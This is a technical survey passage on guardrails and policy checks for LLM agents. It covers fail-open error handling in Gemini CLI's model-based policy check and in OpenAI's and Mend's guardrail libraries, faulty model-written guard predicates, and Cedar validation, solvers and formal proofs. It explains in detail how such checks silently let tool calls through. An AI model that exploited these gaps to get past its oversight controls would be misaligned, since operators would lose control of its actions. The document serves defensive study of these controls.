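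The main result, that 63% of the expected constraints were unmet, combines the last four rows. This figure is not the share of call sites or safety checks that are broken. Many of the constraints concern details such as prompt wording or reply format, and a program with a partial check may work correctly most of the time. Only 50 of the 496 call sites use a judgment or score from the model to decide what the program does.

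The researchers also sorted the gaps by cause. One cause was fail-open handling, in which the program responds to an invalid reply or a failure by substituting a default value or passing it on as a normal result. This accounted for 57 of the 130 conflicting verdicts (44%). Those 57 cases are about 2% of all 2,699 expected constraints. Including gaps with other verdicts, fail-open handling caused 146 gaps in 30 of the 40 systems.

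At 82% of the call sites, the code checked something both before and after the call, but only 5.3% of sites satisfied their whole expected contract, so counting checks would have made these programs look much better than they were. Gaps were most common after the call, where 72% of the expected constraints were unmet. At that stage, programs mostly cleaned up replies and retried failed requests, and much less often checked that a value was on an allowed list or within a range.

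The researchers traced all 1,697 gaps to the code that uses the model's output and found 290 where a harmful value could lead to an action. For 114 of these, enforcing the missing constraint would have prevented the harm or limited how it could occur. The 114 gaps belonged to 60 separate defects, and 38 of those defects had the predicted effect in tests. Small code changes stopped the original failure in all 38 cases, and 23 of the changes also closed every related case. The researchers sent the patches to the maintainers.

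Fail-open handling plays almost no part in this last group. Of the group's 146 gaps, 23 were among the 290, but fixing the fail-open behaviour would have narrowed the harm in one case and prevented it in none. The study therefore shows that the pattern is widespread, but it found hardly any cases in which the pattern alone made harm possible. The screening may have missed some because it excluded features that are off by default and looked for harmful values that come from an attacker or a model's mistake. An outage can disable a fail-open check without either.

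The 63% also depends on the researchers' view of what a program should check, and other experts might disagree with it. The specification agent had read the code, so an expected contract could in principle repeat assumptions from it. Reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for this reason, but excluding them changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point. The results apply to open-source agents, each at one point in its development.

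### The policy check in Gemini CLI

Weng and colleagues' clearest example of fail-open handling is an optional policy check in Gemini CLI. It sends a proposed tool call and a security policy to a language model, which must answer allow, deny or ask the user. The model makes the judgement, so the check has no written guard predicate. But the defect is in the code around the model, and the same code would also disable a written guard.

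The code returns "allow" if the request to the model fails or if the reply is empty or unreadable. If the tool has no policy, the code has the model judge the call against an empty policy. Five of the function's six exits allow the tool call, and the code can deny a call only if it can read the model's reply.

Two later guards should have limited the damage. Both block the tool call if a check raises an exception. But by the time they run, the policy check has already replaced the exception with an ordinary approval, so neither guard has any reason to act:

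| Event | Result of the policy check | Later guards | Tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers "deny" | deny | not needed | blocked |
| The request fails, check as written | allow | see a normal approval | **goes ahead** |
| The request fails, check passes on the exception | exception | fail closed | blocked |

The bottom row shows one possible repair, which removes code and leaves the decision to guards that already handle failures correctly. Another option is to return "ask the user" after a failure. According to Google's *Policy engine*, Gemini CLI treats this verdict as a denial when no user is present. If the policy check follows the same convention, a developer at the keyboard could keep working during an outage, while an unattended script would stop. A missing policy should have its own result, so that an operator can tell an approved call from one that had no policy.

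The check is probably the one that Mintlify lists as `security.enableConseca`, which uses a language model to create and enforce security policies and is off by default. If so, the defect would affect only users who had turned the check on.

It is unclear whether Google has fixed this. Google's *Latest stable release* (2026), which describes version 0.64.0 of 13 October, does not mention the check. Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) does not mention it either in the notes for the nine preceding releases, back to version 0.55.1 in August. The closest entries are for version 0.58.0, which changed how a configuration file declares safety checkers, and version 0.59.0, which made the decision whether to trust a project folder fail closed. Neither entry describes a change to what happens when the model's reply is missing or unreadable. A fix could still be part of a change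 with a more general title.

### A hook that blocks on failure

Park, Kim and Shim (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, handle the same failures in the opposite way. PolicyGuard is a hook, a program that a coding agent runs at a fixed point in its work. It checks the user's prompt for passwords, personal data and confidential information before the text reaches the coding model. Like the check in Gemini CLI, it asks a language model, which judges the prompt by a policy in plain English. PolicyGuard blocks the prompt in four cases of failure:

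- The model does not answer within a time limit, ten seconds by default.
- The reply is not valid JSON or contains no recognisable decision.
- The request fails, for instance because of a network or login error.
- The reply contains a decision other than allow, block or review.

Park and colleagues argue that a needless block inconveniences the developer, but a leak can't be undone. In their final test with 927 prompts, PolicyGuard blocked or marked for review 96.5% of the prompts with sensitive content, and wrongly blocked 3.0% of the harmless ones. Half of the replies arrived within 0.67 seconds and 95% within 2.4 seconds, so a ten-second limit would seldom block a prompt just because the model was slow.

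Invalid JSON was a bigger problem, affecting 93 of the 927 replies. Under its rule on parse failures, PolicyGuard should have blocked those 93 prompts, but the researchers report that a fallback method extracted decisions from the replies. The measured false-positive rate therefore does not reflect the full effect of the rule. If harmless and sensitive prompts produced invalid replies equally often, blocking all 93 would have raised the rate from 3% to about 13%.

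A fallback can be reasonable if it accepts only an unambiguous decision, but a loose one can repeat STORM's mistake of finding an approval in a reply that contains none. Choosing a model that keeps to the format can also reduce needless blocks. With the same policy, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Ministral 8B always returned valid JSON, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 84.5% of the time. But they stopped fewer of the sensitive prompts (86.4% and 89.7%) than PolicyGuard's main model did.

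PolicyGuard can apply its four rules only while its code is running. If the hook crashes at startup or the coding agent cannot find it, whether the prompt goes through depends on how the agent handles failed hooks. An operator who relies on a fail-closed hook therefore also needs to know what the agent does when the hook returns no result.

### Error defaults in guardrail libraries

Many developers get the calling code from a library, which has its own defaults. OpenAI's Guardrails replaces the usual interface to OpenAI's models with one that also runs safety checks. If a check finds a violation, the library raises an exception, which stops the request unless the developer's code handles it differently. If a check cannot run, the request continues by default. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the library then returns `tripwire_triggered=False`, the same value as for a check that found nothing.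 The TypeScript version has the same default.

The documentation's example of such a failure is an invalid model name. Unlike a brief network outage, a mistyped model name in the configuration makes the guardrail fail on every request, so it never blocks anything. To detect this, the calling code has to read not only the verdict but also a separate field of the result, `execution_failed`, which OpenAI sets to true when a check did not run properly.

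OpenAI calls the default "Fail-Safe Mode", although in many other fields, such as railway signalling, a fail-safe system stops when something breaks. Developers can select the stricter "Fail-Secure Mode" with `raise_guardrail_errors=True`, which makes the library raise an exception if a check fails to run. If the developer's code catches this exception and continues, it restores the default behaviour.

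Mend, a software security company, offers a library with the same default for failed checks, according to Mend's *Error handling*. Mend's *Enforcement* explains that it differs in that, when a check succeeds and finds a violation, the library by default returns the violation as a result and raises no exception. A program that doesn't read the result continues, as Skyvern did after its engine denied the click. The setting `suppress_enforcement=False` turns violations into exceptions.

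| Library and settings | Check cannot run | Check finds a violation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | request continues | exception |
| OpenAI, `raise_guardrail_errors=True` | exception | exception |
| Mend, default | request continues | result returned, request continues |
| Mend, `raise_guardrail_errors=True` and `suppress_enforcement=False` | exception | exception |

Not all systems continue after a failure. In Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience V1 API*, the `fail_open` option for guardrails that use a language model is false by default, so an error in the model blocks the request unless a developer sets the option to true. The Guardrails AI library retries model calls after certain errors, such as timeouts and connection failures, with increasing pauses of up to 60 seconds. It raises an exception for other errors. Retrying reduces the number of failed checks,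 so fewer requests have to be either blocked or allowed through unchecked.

A check can also return its result too late to be useful. OpenAI's library runs "preflight" checks before the request to the model and "input" checks at the same time as the request. A check meant to keep confidential text from reaching the model belongs in the preflight stage, because an input check may find the violation after the text has been sent.

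Even a timely block can lose its effect later in a conversation. If the program adds a user's message to the conversation history before the check, a blocked message stays there, and the program sends it to the model with every later turn. OpenAI's sample code adds messages only after they have passed the checks.

Gemini CLI's documentation describes two cases in which the agent ignores correct rules. Rules in a project's own policy folder currently have no effect, and Google advises users to put them in the user or administrator folder instead. According to Google's *Policy engine*, Gemini CLI also ignores all the rules in the administrator folder if the folder fails a security check, which is meant to prevent other users of the computer from adding rules that give them more rights.

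It makes sense to distrust a folder that others may have changed, but ignoring it also removes genuine restrictions. A wrong access setting could disable an organization's ban on a dangerous command while the agent continues to work. Refusing to start until somebody corrects the setting would avoid both risks. If the agent has to keep running, it could instead use a strict built-in set of rules.

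## Guard predicates written by language models

Organizations usually have their rules in prose long before they have guards, and somebody has to turn each sentence into a condition that a policy engine can evaluate. A shop's refund policy alone may run to several pages. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, call this manual work the bottleneck of hand-written rules such as Reddy and colleagues' airline gates. Several systems therefore have a language model write the guards. These guards are often ordinary Python, which can go wrong in more ways than a condition in a policy language, and sometimes nobody reads them before the engine uses them.

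### From a sentence to a Python function

Wang and colleagues generate predicates for AgentSpec by giving a model a description of the agent's domain, its tools, the safety requirement and a few example functions. The model writes a Python function that takes the user's input and the trajectory, and returns `True` if it detects a violation and `False` otherwise. *VeriGuard* (2025) uses a similar prompt to turn a requirement, such as a ban on emails to addresses outside the company, into a policy function. It also uses a model to extract the function's parameters from the agent's text at run time, so a correct function can still receive a wrong value.

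An instruction to return `False` "otherwise" leaves no result for a check that failed. A model may follow it with code like this, here simplified to a single tool call:

```
def over_refund_limit(call):
    try:
        return float(call["amount"]) > 500
    except Exception:
        return False
```

The function works for a refund of 900, even if the amount arrives as text. If the tool's developer renames the field to `refund_amount`, `call["amount"]` raises an exception. The function catches it and returns `False`, so the restrictive rule doesn't fire and the shop pays out 900. The comma in an amount of `"1,200"` has the same effect. Even a fail-closed engine doesn't block these refunds, because no exception reaches it.

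The corrected version has no `try` block:

```
import math

def over_refund_limit(call):
    amount = float(call["amount"])
    if math.isnan(amount):
        raise ValueError("refund amount is not a number")
    return amount > 500
```

A missing field or unreadable amount now raises an exception, so a fail-closed engine blocks the refund, though an engine that skips failed rules would not. The extra check is necessary because `float` converts the text `"nan"` to NaN without raising an exception.

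The fault can also occur without a `try` block. The expression `call.get("amount", 0)` substitutes 0 for a missing amount, and 0 is below the limit. Reviewers of generated guards should therefore look for default values as well as `except` branches that return a result.

*ActGov* (2026) has the model write rules in a small deterministic language instead of free-form Python. The prompt includes the tools' schemas, which list their parameters. The rules' conditions may refer only to listed kinds of facts, such as the tool's name, its arguments and the earlier steps of the task. This leaves fewer ways for an error to go unnoticed, though the model can still choose the wrong condition.

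### AgentSpec's experiment with OpenAI o1

In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's o1 could write AgentSpec rules for a coding agent, a household robot and a self-driving car. The prompt described the agent and its tools and included three rules with their predicate functions. For the coding agent and the robot, it also included a tenth of the risky scenarios as examples, and the researchers tested the rules on the rest. The car had too few scenarios to split this way, so o1 saw none of them.

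| Agent | Risky scenarios | Used as examples | Rules | Risky test cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 750 | 75 | 25 | 87.26% |
| Household robot | 250 | 25 | 10 | 95.56% |
| Self-driving car | 8 | 0 | 6 | 62.50% (5 of 8) |

For the robot, Wang and colleagues report 95.56% precision (the share of the rules' interventions that were justified) and 70.96% recall (the share of risky cases in which the rules intervened). But they also give 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules caught, which would make it the recall.

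The precision and recall labels may be swapped. The robot had 225 test scenarios, and 95.56% is 215 of them, but 70.96% doesn't match any whole number of scenarios. Wang and colleagues also used safe tasks to calculate the 70.96%, and such tasks affect precision but not recall. If the labels are swapped, the rules missed about 4% of the hazards, and 29% of their interventions were unnecessary. If the labels are correct, the rules missed 29% of the hazards. The paper's explanation of the lower figure mentions missed hazards, which supports the labels as printed.

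Every cause of failure that Wang and colleagues describe is an inadequate rule condition. Some rules for the coding agent matched only the sensitive files named in the examples and missed similar ones. A rule about misplaced candles did not check whether the robot was picking up a lighted candle, and another did not classify heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. A third banned all pouring, even onto a houseplant. One rule for the car applied a speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane.

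The other misses may not have had the same kind of cause as these examples. The researchers do not report how many predicates raised an exception or how AgentSpec handled one. A predicate that caught its own exception and returned `False` would have counted as an ordinary miss. Even the kettle could have gone undetected because the function looked up its contents under the wrong name. Separating the causes would require a log of every exception, including those the predicates caught themselves.

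### Revising rules with a fixed set of predicates

Instead of having a model write new functions, AutoSpec recombines existing ones. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, start with AgentSpec rules written by experts and a library of 16 to 24 predicates for each type of agent. They also need traces, which are records of what an agent did, each with a label of "safe" or "unsafe". AutoSpec repeats four steps:

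1. It runs the current rules on the traces and collects the false alarms and the misses.
2. It uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for a short logical formula that is true of one set of examples and false of another. The formula here has to separate the missed unsafe traces from the wrongly flagged safe ones.
3. It uses the predicates in that formula to generate possible edits. An edit can add a condition or an exception to a rule, remove a condition, or add a new rule.
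4. It keeps the edit that gives the best score on the traces and stops if none improves the score.

In Ma and colleagues' example, a rule flags every script that makes a network call. It wrongly flags scripts that download software packages, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses a script that sends passwords to an outside server through a separate process, because the predicate `net_call` does not detect calls made this way. AutoSpec adds a rule for scripts that both read credentials and contact an external host. This catches the script but does not fix `net_call`, so other rules that use the predicate still miss such calls.

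The score is mainly F1, which combines false alarms and misses:

F1 = 2*C* / (2*C* + *A* + *M*)

Here *C* is the number of unsafe traces caught, *A* the number of false alarms and *M* the number of misses. In tests with 191 traces of a coding agent and 100 of a household robot, the results were:

| Agent | Rules | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | written by experts | 54.4% | 97.4% | 0.698 |
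| Coding agent | revised by AutoSpec | 96.0% | 100% | 0.980 |
| Household robot | written by experts | 100% | 32.7% | 0.493 |
| Household robot | revised by AutoSpec | 92.5% | 94.2% | 0.933 |

Ma and colleagues say these results come from traces that AutoSpec had not used for its revisions, but the numbers do not fit this description. The robot's results cover all 52 unsafe traces in its dataset. For the coding agent, the expert rules' results imply 38 unsafe traces and AutoSpec's imply 48, so the two rows apparently come from different tests. A separate experiment that set aside 30% of the tasks is probably a better guide. The revised rules reached an F1 of 0.957 for the coding agent and 0.842 for the robot in that experiment.

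The fixed library prevents AutoSpec from introducing a misspelt field or a new `except` branch, but it doesn't protect against faults already in the library. If a predicate always returns false because a field was renamed, it can't help distinguish safe traces from unsafe ones. AutoSpec then builds rules from other predicates, and the score may recover even though the faulty predicate hasn't been fixed.

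F1 also gives a miss the same weight as a false alarm, so AutoSpec can accept an edit that removes two false alarms and adds one miss. That edit would hurt the shop, because a wrongly paid refund costs far more than a wrongly blocked one. An operator could reject any edit to a restrictive rule that adds a miss.

### A new policy for every task

Sapien, a policy engine developed at Google, generates new guards each time a user gives the agent a task. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, have a model read the user's request and the tool documentation and write a policy of two parts. One is an expression that specifies which tool calls the agent may make and in what order. The other is a set of Python predicates that check the arguments. For a request to refund an order, up to a limit of 500, the policy might be:

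```
get_order@order . process_refund(amount=PREDICATE(within_limit))

def within_limit(amount):
    return amount <= min(500, order.result["total"])
```

The agent has to call `get_order` first. Sapien stores the result as `order`, and the predicate compares the proposed refund with both the limit and the order's total. The model drafts a policy and then checks it in a second call against a list of requirements that includes valid syntax, but no person has to review it.

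Sapien denies every tool call that the policy does not permit, so a predicate that returns false blocks the call. An `except` branch that returns `False` therefore causes a needless denial in Sapien, whereas in AgentSpec's refund rule it let the refund through. Tiffany and colleagues do not explain what happens if a predicate raises an exception, for example because the order has no `total` field. The safe response would be to deny the call and report the exception separately from an ordinary denial.

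When a predicate returns false, Sapien tells the agent which argument failed and includes the predicate's source code. The agent can use this to correct its call but not the predicate. In one case, a predicate required "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the database had "London Luxury". On AgentDojo, a benchmark of mostly short tasks, the agent followed only 17 of 54 denied calls with a permitted one, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a denial failed. On the longer tasks of a second benchmark, Toolathlon, the agent resolved 84% of denials within one retry. Overall, Sapien completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an agent without a policy.

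A policy that denies by default can still permit too much. Sapien does not constrain arguments that the policy leaves out. In one of AgentDojo's test cases, the model misnamed a parameter, so the predicate did not apply to the real one. If the refund policy constrained `refund_amount` while the tool's parameter was `amount`, the agent could refund any sum. Tiffany and colleagues point out that comparing the policy with the tool's schema would catch this error.

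They also examined which harmful goals each policy would allow if someone else controlled the agent. On AgentDojo, the policies ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 cases, depending on the model. Imprecise policies, including the one with the misnamed parameter, accounted for 1.8% of the remaining cases on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon. Most of the other remaining cases depended on the meaning of a text, such as whether a summary was faithful, which ordinary code cannot judge.

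### Cedar policies from plain English

AWS's AgentCore makes the schema comparison part of generating a policy. A developer describes a rule in English, and the service uses the gateway's schema to write it in Cedar. In AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, a sentence that lets the user `refund-agent` process refunds under 500 dollars becomes a `permit` with this condition:

```
principal.hasTag("username") &&
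principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&
context.input.amount < 500
```

The first line guards against a missing username. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service also looks for policies that are too permissive or too restrictive and for conditions that can never be true. The results stay available for a week, according to AWS's *PolicyGeneration*, so that the developer can review them before creating a policy. AWS applies the schema checks even if the developer chooses to ignore the other findings.

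If the model had written `refund_amount` instead of `amount`, checking the policy against the schema could reveal the error before any refund is issued. Cedar also has no equivalent of Python's `except`, so the model cannot write a policy that catches its own errors. But Cedar skips any policy that causes an error during evaluation, so detecting a faulty `forbid` in advance matters here too.

A schema check cannot determine which meaning of an ambiguous English sentence is intended. AWS warns against conditions such as "A or B and C". Suppose the shop allows refunds if "the customer is verified or a supervisor has approved and the amount is less than 500". The limit could apply to every refund, or only to refunds that a supervisor has approved, which would let a verified customer receive 900. Both versions use existing fields with the right types, so both pass the schema check, but a developer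 can tell them apart by testing a refund of 900 to a verified customer.

AWS has since extended the authoring tool to Dogwood, a language for rules that depend on earlier actions. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists rate limits, required sequences of tool calls and cumulative effects among Dogwood's uses. A daily limit on an agent's total refunds would be one such rule.

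### How often generated guards fail

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often model-written Python guards crash or catch their own exceptions. The available figures from 2026 mostly concern policy languages, whose compilers and validators reject some faulty rules before use. Python's syntax check would accept a function that reads a missing field.

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) generated 389 policies in Rego, of which 18 (4.6%) failed to compile because of syntax errors. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) compared asking Claude for the Rego directly with using a pipeline that extracts the parts of each policy and validates them before and after writing the Rego. When asked directly, Claude returned executable output for only 77 of 372 policies, and all 77 compiled. *Reparo* (2026) generated policies for existing software projects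 and repaired invalid ones. After repair, all of Claude Sonnet 5's policies and at least 99% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's were valid.

Valid policies often gave wrong answers in tests:

| Source | Language | Valid | Requests to allow: tests passed | Requests to deny: tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prose2Policy (P2P)* | Rego | 95.3% | 82.2% | 98.9% |
| *Structured Decomposition*, direct request, 77 policies | Rego | 100% | 85.7% | 96.1% |
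| *Structured Decomposition*, pipeline, same 77 policies | Rego | 97.4% | 92.2% | 97.4% |

The high scores in the last column are weak evidence that the guards work. If a policy denies by default and its only permissive rule never fires, it passes every test that expects a denial. Only tests that expect an approval can reveal this defect. Some failures on those tests may come from errors in the tests, and *Prose2Policy* attributes most of its own such failures to the automatic generation of tests for complex policies.

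Reparo compared its policies' decisions with expected answers that it had generated independently. The decisions matched the expected answers in 82.0% to 86.5% of cases for Cedar and 76.3% to 80.2% for Rego. For OpenFGA, which bases permissions on relationships between users and objects, agreement was at least 98.2%. Most OpenFGA cases depended on one condition or none, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego cases depended on six or more. A disagreement can also mean that the expected answer was wrong, not the policy.

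Policies with errors that grant too much access can also load successfully. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), the researchers loaded the generated policies into a reference implementation from NIST, the US standards institute. Of 715 permissions, 98 (13.7%) gave more access than the original text allowed.

Yu and colleagues provide the figures closest to agents' tool calls. Their compiler, NOMOS, uses a model to extract rules from a written policy with a fixed vocabulary of predicates, then checks the rules without a model. With an open model of 26 billion parameters, 36.7% of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 13.2% of 53 for a retailer had structural defects. Some rules read arguments that their tool does not accept. One blocked all tools until the user had logged in, including the two needed for login. A larger model made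 fewer such mistakes, but 6 of its 91 candidates still read a nonexistent argument.

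## Schema validation and formal proof

Operators can find many faulty guards before an agent makes its first tool call. A type checker can compare a rule with a schema that lists the tools and their fields, and a solver can search for an action that would make the guard true. Developers can also prove that a policy engine follows its specification for every possible input, which testing cannot establish.

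### Cedar's type checker

In an example from Cedar's documentation, a schema describes a company's employees. Every employee has a `name`, which is text, and a `jobLevel`, which is a number. Some also have a `numberOfLaptops`. Somebody then writes this policy (shortened here):

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"remoteAccess", resource)
when {
    principal.numberOfLatpops < 5 &&
    principal.name > 3 &&
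    principal.jobLevel == "somethingelse"
};
```

Cedar's validator, the program that checks policies against a schema, finds a fault in each condition:

| Condition | Fault | Validator reports | Result at run time, if evaluated alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| `numberOfLatpops < 5` | misspelt attribute | error | error |
| `name > 3` | compares text with a number | error | error |
| `jobLevel == "somethingelse"` | compares a number with text | warning | false, without an error |

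Without the validator, the author would find these faults one at a time, because evaluation stops at the first error. Even after the author corrects the spelling of `numberOfLaptops`, the validator requires a `has` check before the policy reads the attribute, because it is optional.

In a `forbid`, the warning about `jobLevel` would matter as much as the errors, because the restriction would never apply. A misspelt tool name in a policy's scope is just as hard to notice, because a `forbid` for `Action::"proces_refund"` matches no request and causes no error. However, the validator reports the unknown action.

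For the online shop, part of the schema might look like this:

```
entity User { isTrainee: Bool };
entity Gateway;

action process_refund appliesTo {
    principal: [User],
    resource: [Gateway],
    context: { input: { amount: Long, currency?: String } }
};

action web_search appliesTo {
    principal: [User],
    resource: [Gateway],
    context: { input: { query: String } }
};
```

`Long` is Cedar's type for whole numbers, and the question mark makes `currency` optional. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, the paper that introduced the language, explain that the validator checks a policy separately for every combination of action, principal type and resource type in the schema. Suppose the author forgets to name the refund tool in the scope:

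```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 };
```

The check succeeds for `process_refund` but fails for `web_search`, which has no amount, so the validator rejects the policy. If the author puts `action == Action::"process_refund" &&` before the comparison, the validator determines that this test is always false for `web_search`. It then skips the rest of the condition for that tool, as the engine would at run time, and accepts the policy. If a policy is false for every combination, the validator warns that it can never apply.

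The validator also catches the order-dependent currency rule, `context.input.currency != "EUR" || context.input.amount > 500`, because it reads an optional field without a check. This version passes:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
unless {
    context.input has currency &&
    context.input.currency == "EUR" &&
    context.input.amount <= 500
};
```

If the currency is missing, this `forbid` blocks the refund.

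### The soundness theorem and its exceptions

Cedar's developers proved a theorem called validation soundness. In words, if a policy passes validation, and the request and the data about users and resources fit the schema, evaluating the policy produces true or false rather than an error. Cedar's documentation lists three exceptions:

- **Integer overflow.** Cedar stores whole numbers in 64 bits and raises an error if a calculation exceeds the largest one, 9,223,372,036,854,775,807.
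- **Missing entities.** An entity is the record of a user or resource. If the application does not supply a record, any attempt to read its attributes fails.
- **Malformed extension values.** Cedar builds IP addresses and decimal numbers from text, which fails for an address such as `"XYZ"`. In strict mode, the default, the validator accepts only text written out in the policy and checks it in advance, so this error can occur only outside strict mode.

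A missing entity can disable a restriction that has passed validation. Suppose the shop allows its staff to use the agent's tools but wants to stop trainees from issuing refunds above 100:

```
permit (principal, action, resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { principal.isTrainee && context.input.amount > 100 };
```

Both policies conform to the schema. On her first day, a trainee called Ana asks the agent for a refund of 900, but the staff database hasn't yet passed her record to the application. Cedar cannot read `principal.isTrainee`, so evaluating the `forbid` causes an error and Cedar skips that policy. The `permit` has no conditions, so the refund goes ahead.

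Cedar offers a separate check of whether a request fits the schema, but that check does not confirm that Ana's record exists. The author can instead rewrite the policy to treat a missing record like a trainee's:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
unless {
    (principal has isTrainee && !principal.isTrainee) ||
    context.input.amount <= 100
};
```

Under Cutler and colleagues' evaluation rules, `has` is false when the record is missing. Both parts of the exception are then false for a refund of 900, so the `forbid` blocks the refund.

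The theorem applies only when the policies and the request fit the schema. An amount that arrives as the text `"900"` doesn't fit, so the guard can still fail on that call. Cedar's engine doesn't check policies or requests against the schema when it makes a decision, so the application has to validate policies when it loads them, check each request, and block any call that doesn't fit.

### How Cedar's developers found their own bugs

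A bug in a validator can cause it to accept a faulty policy. Cedar's developers therefore wrote the engine's core twice, in Rust and in Lean. Customers run the Rust version. Lean is a programming language in which developers can also write mathematical proofs that a small program checks step by step. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,673 lines for the Lean model, 5,714 for the proofs and 15,693 for the Rust code. The Rust version is longer partly because it includes optimizations, detailed error messages and parsers that the model lacks.

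The developers proved seven properties of the Lean model, including that validation is sound, that the engine denies a request if any `forbid` is true, and that policy order does not affect the decision. None of the seven rules out skip-on-error, so the proof confirms that the engine follows its design but not that the design is safe for a particular shop.

The proofs apply to the Lean model, so the developers also had to check that the Rust version behaves in the same way. They use differential testing:

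1. A program generates a random schema and then data that fit it.
2. It generates policies and requests that refer to those data.
3. Both versions process the same policies and requests.
4. If the answers differ, at least one version has a bug.

If the developers generated the policies, data and requests independently, most policies would refer to attributes that don't exist and would test only the error handling. Even with the method above, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were just `true` or `false`. The developers added a generator that lowered this share to 9.7%. In 2024, they ran each kind of test for six hours a day. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, puts the number of tests at about 100 million a night.

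By 2024, the proofs had revealed 4 bugs and the random tests 21:

| Method | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the validator | 4 | the validator never finished on certain inputs |
| Comparing the Rust and Lean engines | 6 | only the Rust version accepted octal numbers in IP addresses |
| Comparing the Rust and Lean validators | 4 | the Rust validator rejected some valid policies |
| Testing the parser and formatter | 8 | the parser misread text patterns in policies |
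| Testing that validated policies raise no type errors | 3 | the validator mishandled some `has` checks |

The last two kinds of test check a property of the Rust code without comparing it with the model. Differential testing can help correct a specification as well as a program. Some of the differences between the two versions came from mistakes in the Lean model, which for instance rejected the valid IPv6 address `::`.

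Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs the random tests missed. Three were in functions the tests never called, three required malformed policies or schemas that the generators didn't produce, and three depended on rare inputs. One of the rare-input bugs was the validator's endless loop, which a proof had revealed. Another was an error in the Rust implementation of `in`, the operator that tests whether a user belongs to a group. Such an error could make a `forbid` policy miss some members of the group it covers.

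Another Amazon team put the verified code itself into production. According to *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization*, the team replaced an engine written in Java with one written in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and compiled it to readable Java. This removes the need to keep a verified version and a production version in agreement, but the team still had to check whether its specification matched the engine that customers relied on. To do so, it compared the behaviour of the two engines on about 10¹⁵ samples from production.

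### Finding rules that can never fire

A policy can pass every type check and still have a condition that no action meets. Suppose the shop wants to forbid refunds of less than 1 or more than 500, and the author writes "and" instead of "or":

```
context.input.amount < 1 && context.input.amount > 500
```

Both comparisons use an existing field of the right type, and each can be true. To see whether they can be true together, let *a* be the amount, which is a whole number:

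1. *a* < 1 means *a* ≤ 0.
2. *a* > 500 means *a* ≥ 501.
3. Together, they give 501 ≤ *a* ≤ 0, which is impossible because 501 is greater than 0.

The guard is therefore false for every refund. A program called an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does this reasoning automatically. It either shows that no values satisfy a formula or returns values that do. For the corrected rule with "or", it might return 501, which the author can use as a test case.

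Contradictions are harder for people to notice when they involve several fields. Suppose a rule requires an order total above 500, a refund larger than the total, and a refund of at most 500. Any two of these conditions can be true together, but the first two imply a refund above 500, which contradicts the third.

Cutler and colleagues describe a compiler that translates Cedar policies into formulas for a solver. It represents a policy's result as true, false or error, and the solver searches for a request that makes the result true. A policy that fails with an error on every request therefore also counts as one that can never fire. In tests with three example applications, translating and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average. The researchers left out language features that would make the analysis unreliable, such as general loops, so that the solver can always reach an answer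 and its counterexamples correspond to possible requests.

The same method can compare two policies. If a developer uses the solver to check whether AWS's refund guard, `amount < 500`, is equivalent to `amount <= 500`, it returns a refund of exactly 500 as a counterexample. The result doesn't show which guard the shop intended. The solver also won't flag a limit of 50,000 that the author entered in cents for a tool that uses dollars, because a refund can exceed that limit too.

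*AutoCedar* (2026) uses Cedar's validator and solver to improve policies written by a language model. The system first derives a formal target from human-reviewed material. When a policy misses the target, the system tells the model what failed and which way to change the policy, and gives a counterexample if there is one. In 200 cases with a known correct policy, 89.0% of the results were equivalent to it, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. In a separate benchmark of 221 tasks that came with formal targets, AutoCedar met every target. The difference between AutoCedar's results on the two sets suggests that the remaining errors arise mainly in deriving the target from people's requirements, a step the solver cannot check.

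### AgentCore's two validation modes

Amazon's AgentCore validates policies when a developer creates or changes them. AWS's *Policy create and update* describes two modes:

| Mode | Checks against the schema | Looks for policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or ineffective |
|---|---|---|
| `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS` | yes | yes |
| `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS` | yes | no |

With `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, a `forbid` with the impossible condition `amount < 1 && amount > 500` can become active. `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS` analyses the new policy together with all existing ones and rejects the new policy if the analysis produces any finding. But it does not compare the policy with what the developer meant, and it cannot detect in advance that user records will be missing.

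The stricter mode may also reject policies that the developer wants. For example, it could flag a general `permit` for all tools as too permissive, even when several `forbid` policies restrict it. If the developer then switches to `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS` for the whole set, the `forbid` policies are no longer checked for impossible conditions, although the check matters most for them. Using `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS` only for the `permit` avoids this.

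A rejected policy can be easy to overlook. The command that creates a policy returns the status `CREATING` before validation finishes. If validation fails, the status changes to `CREATE_FAILED`, which the developer sees only by running a second command. A deployment script that skips this step may report success even though a new refund limit never took effect.

AWS illustrates the stricter mode with a `forbid` that has this condition:

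```
context.amount > 1000
```

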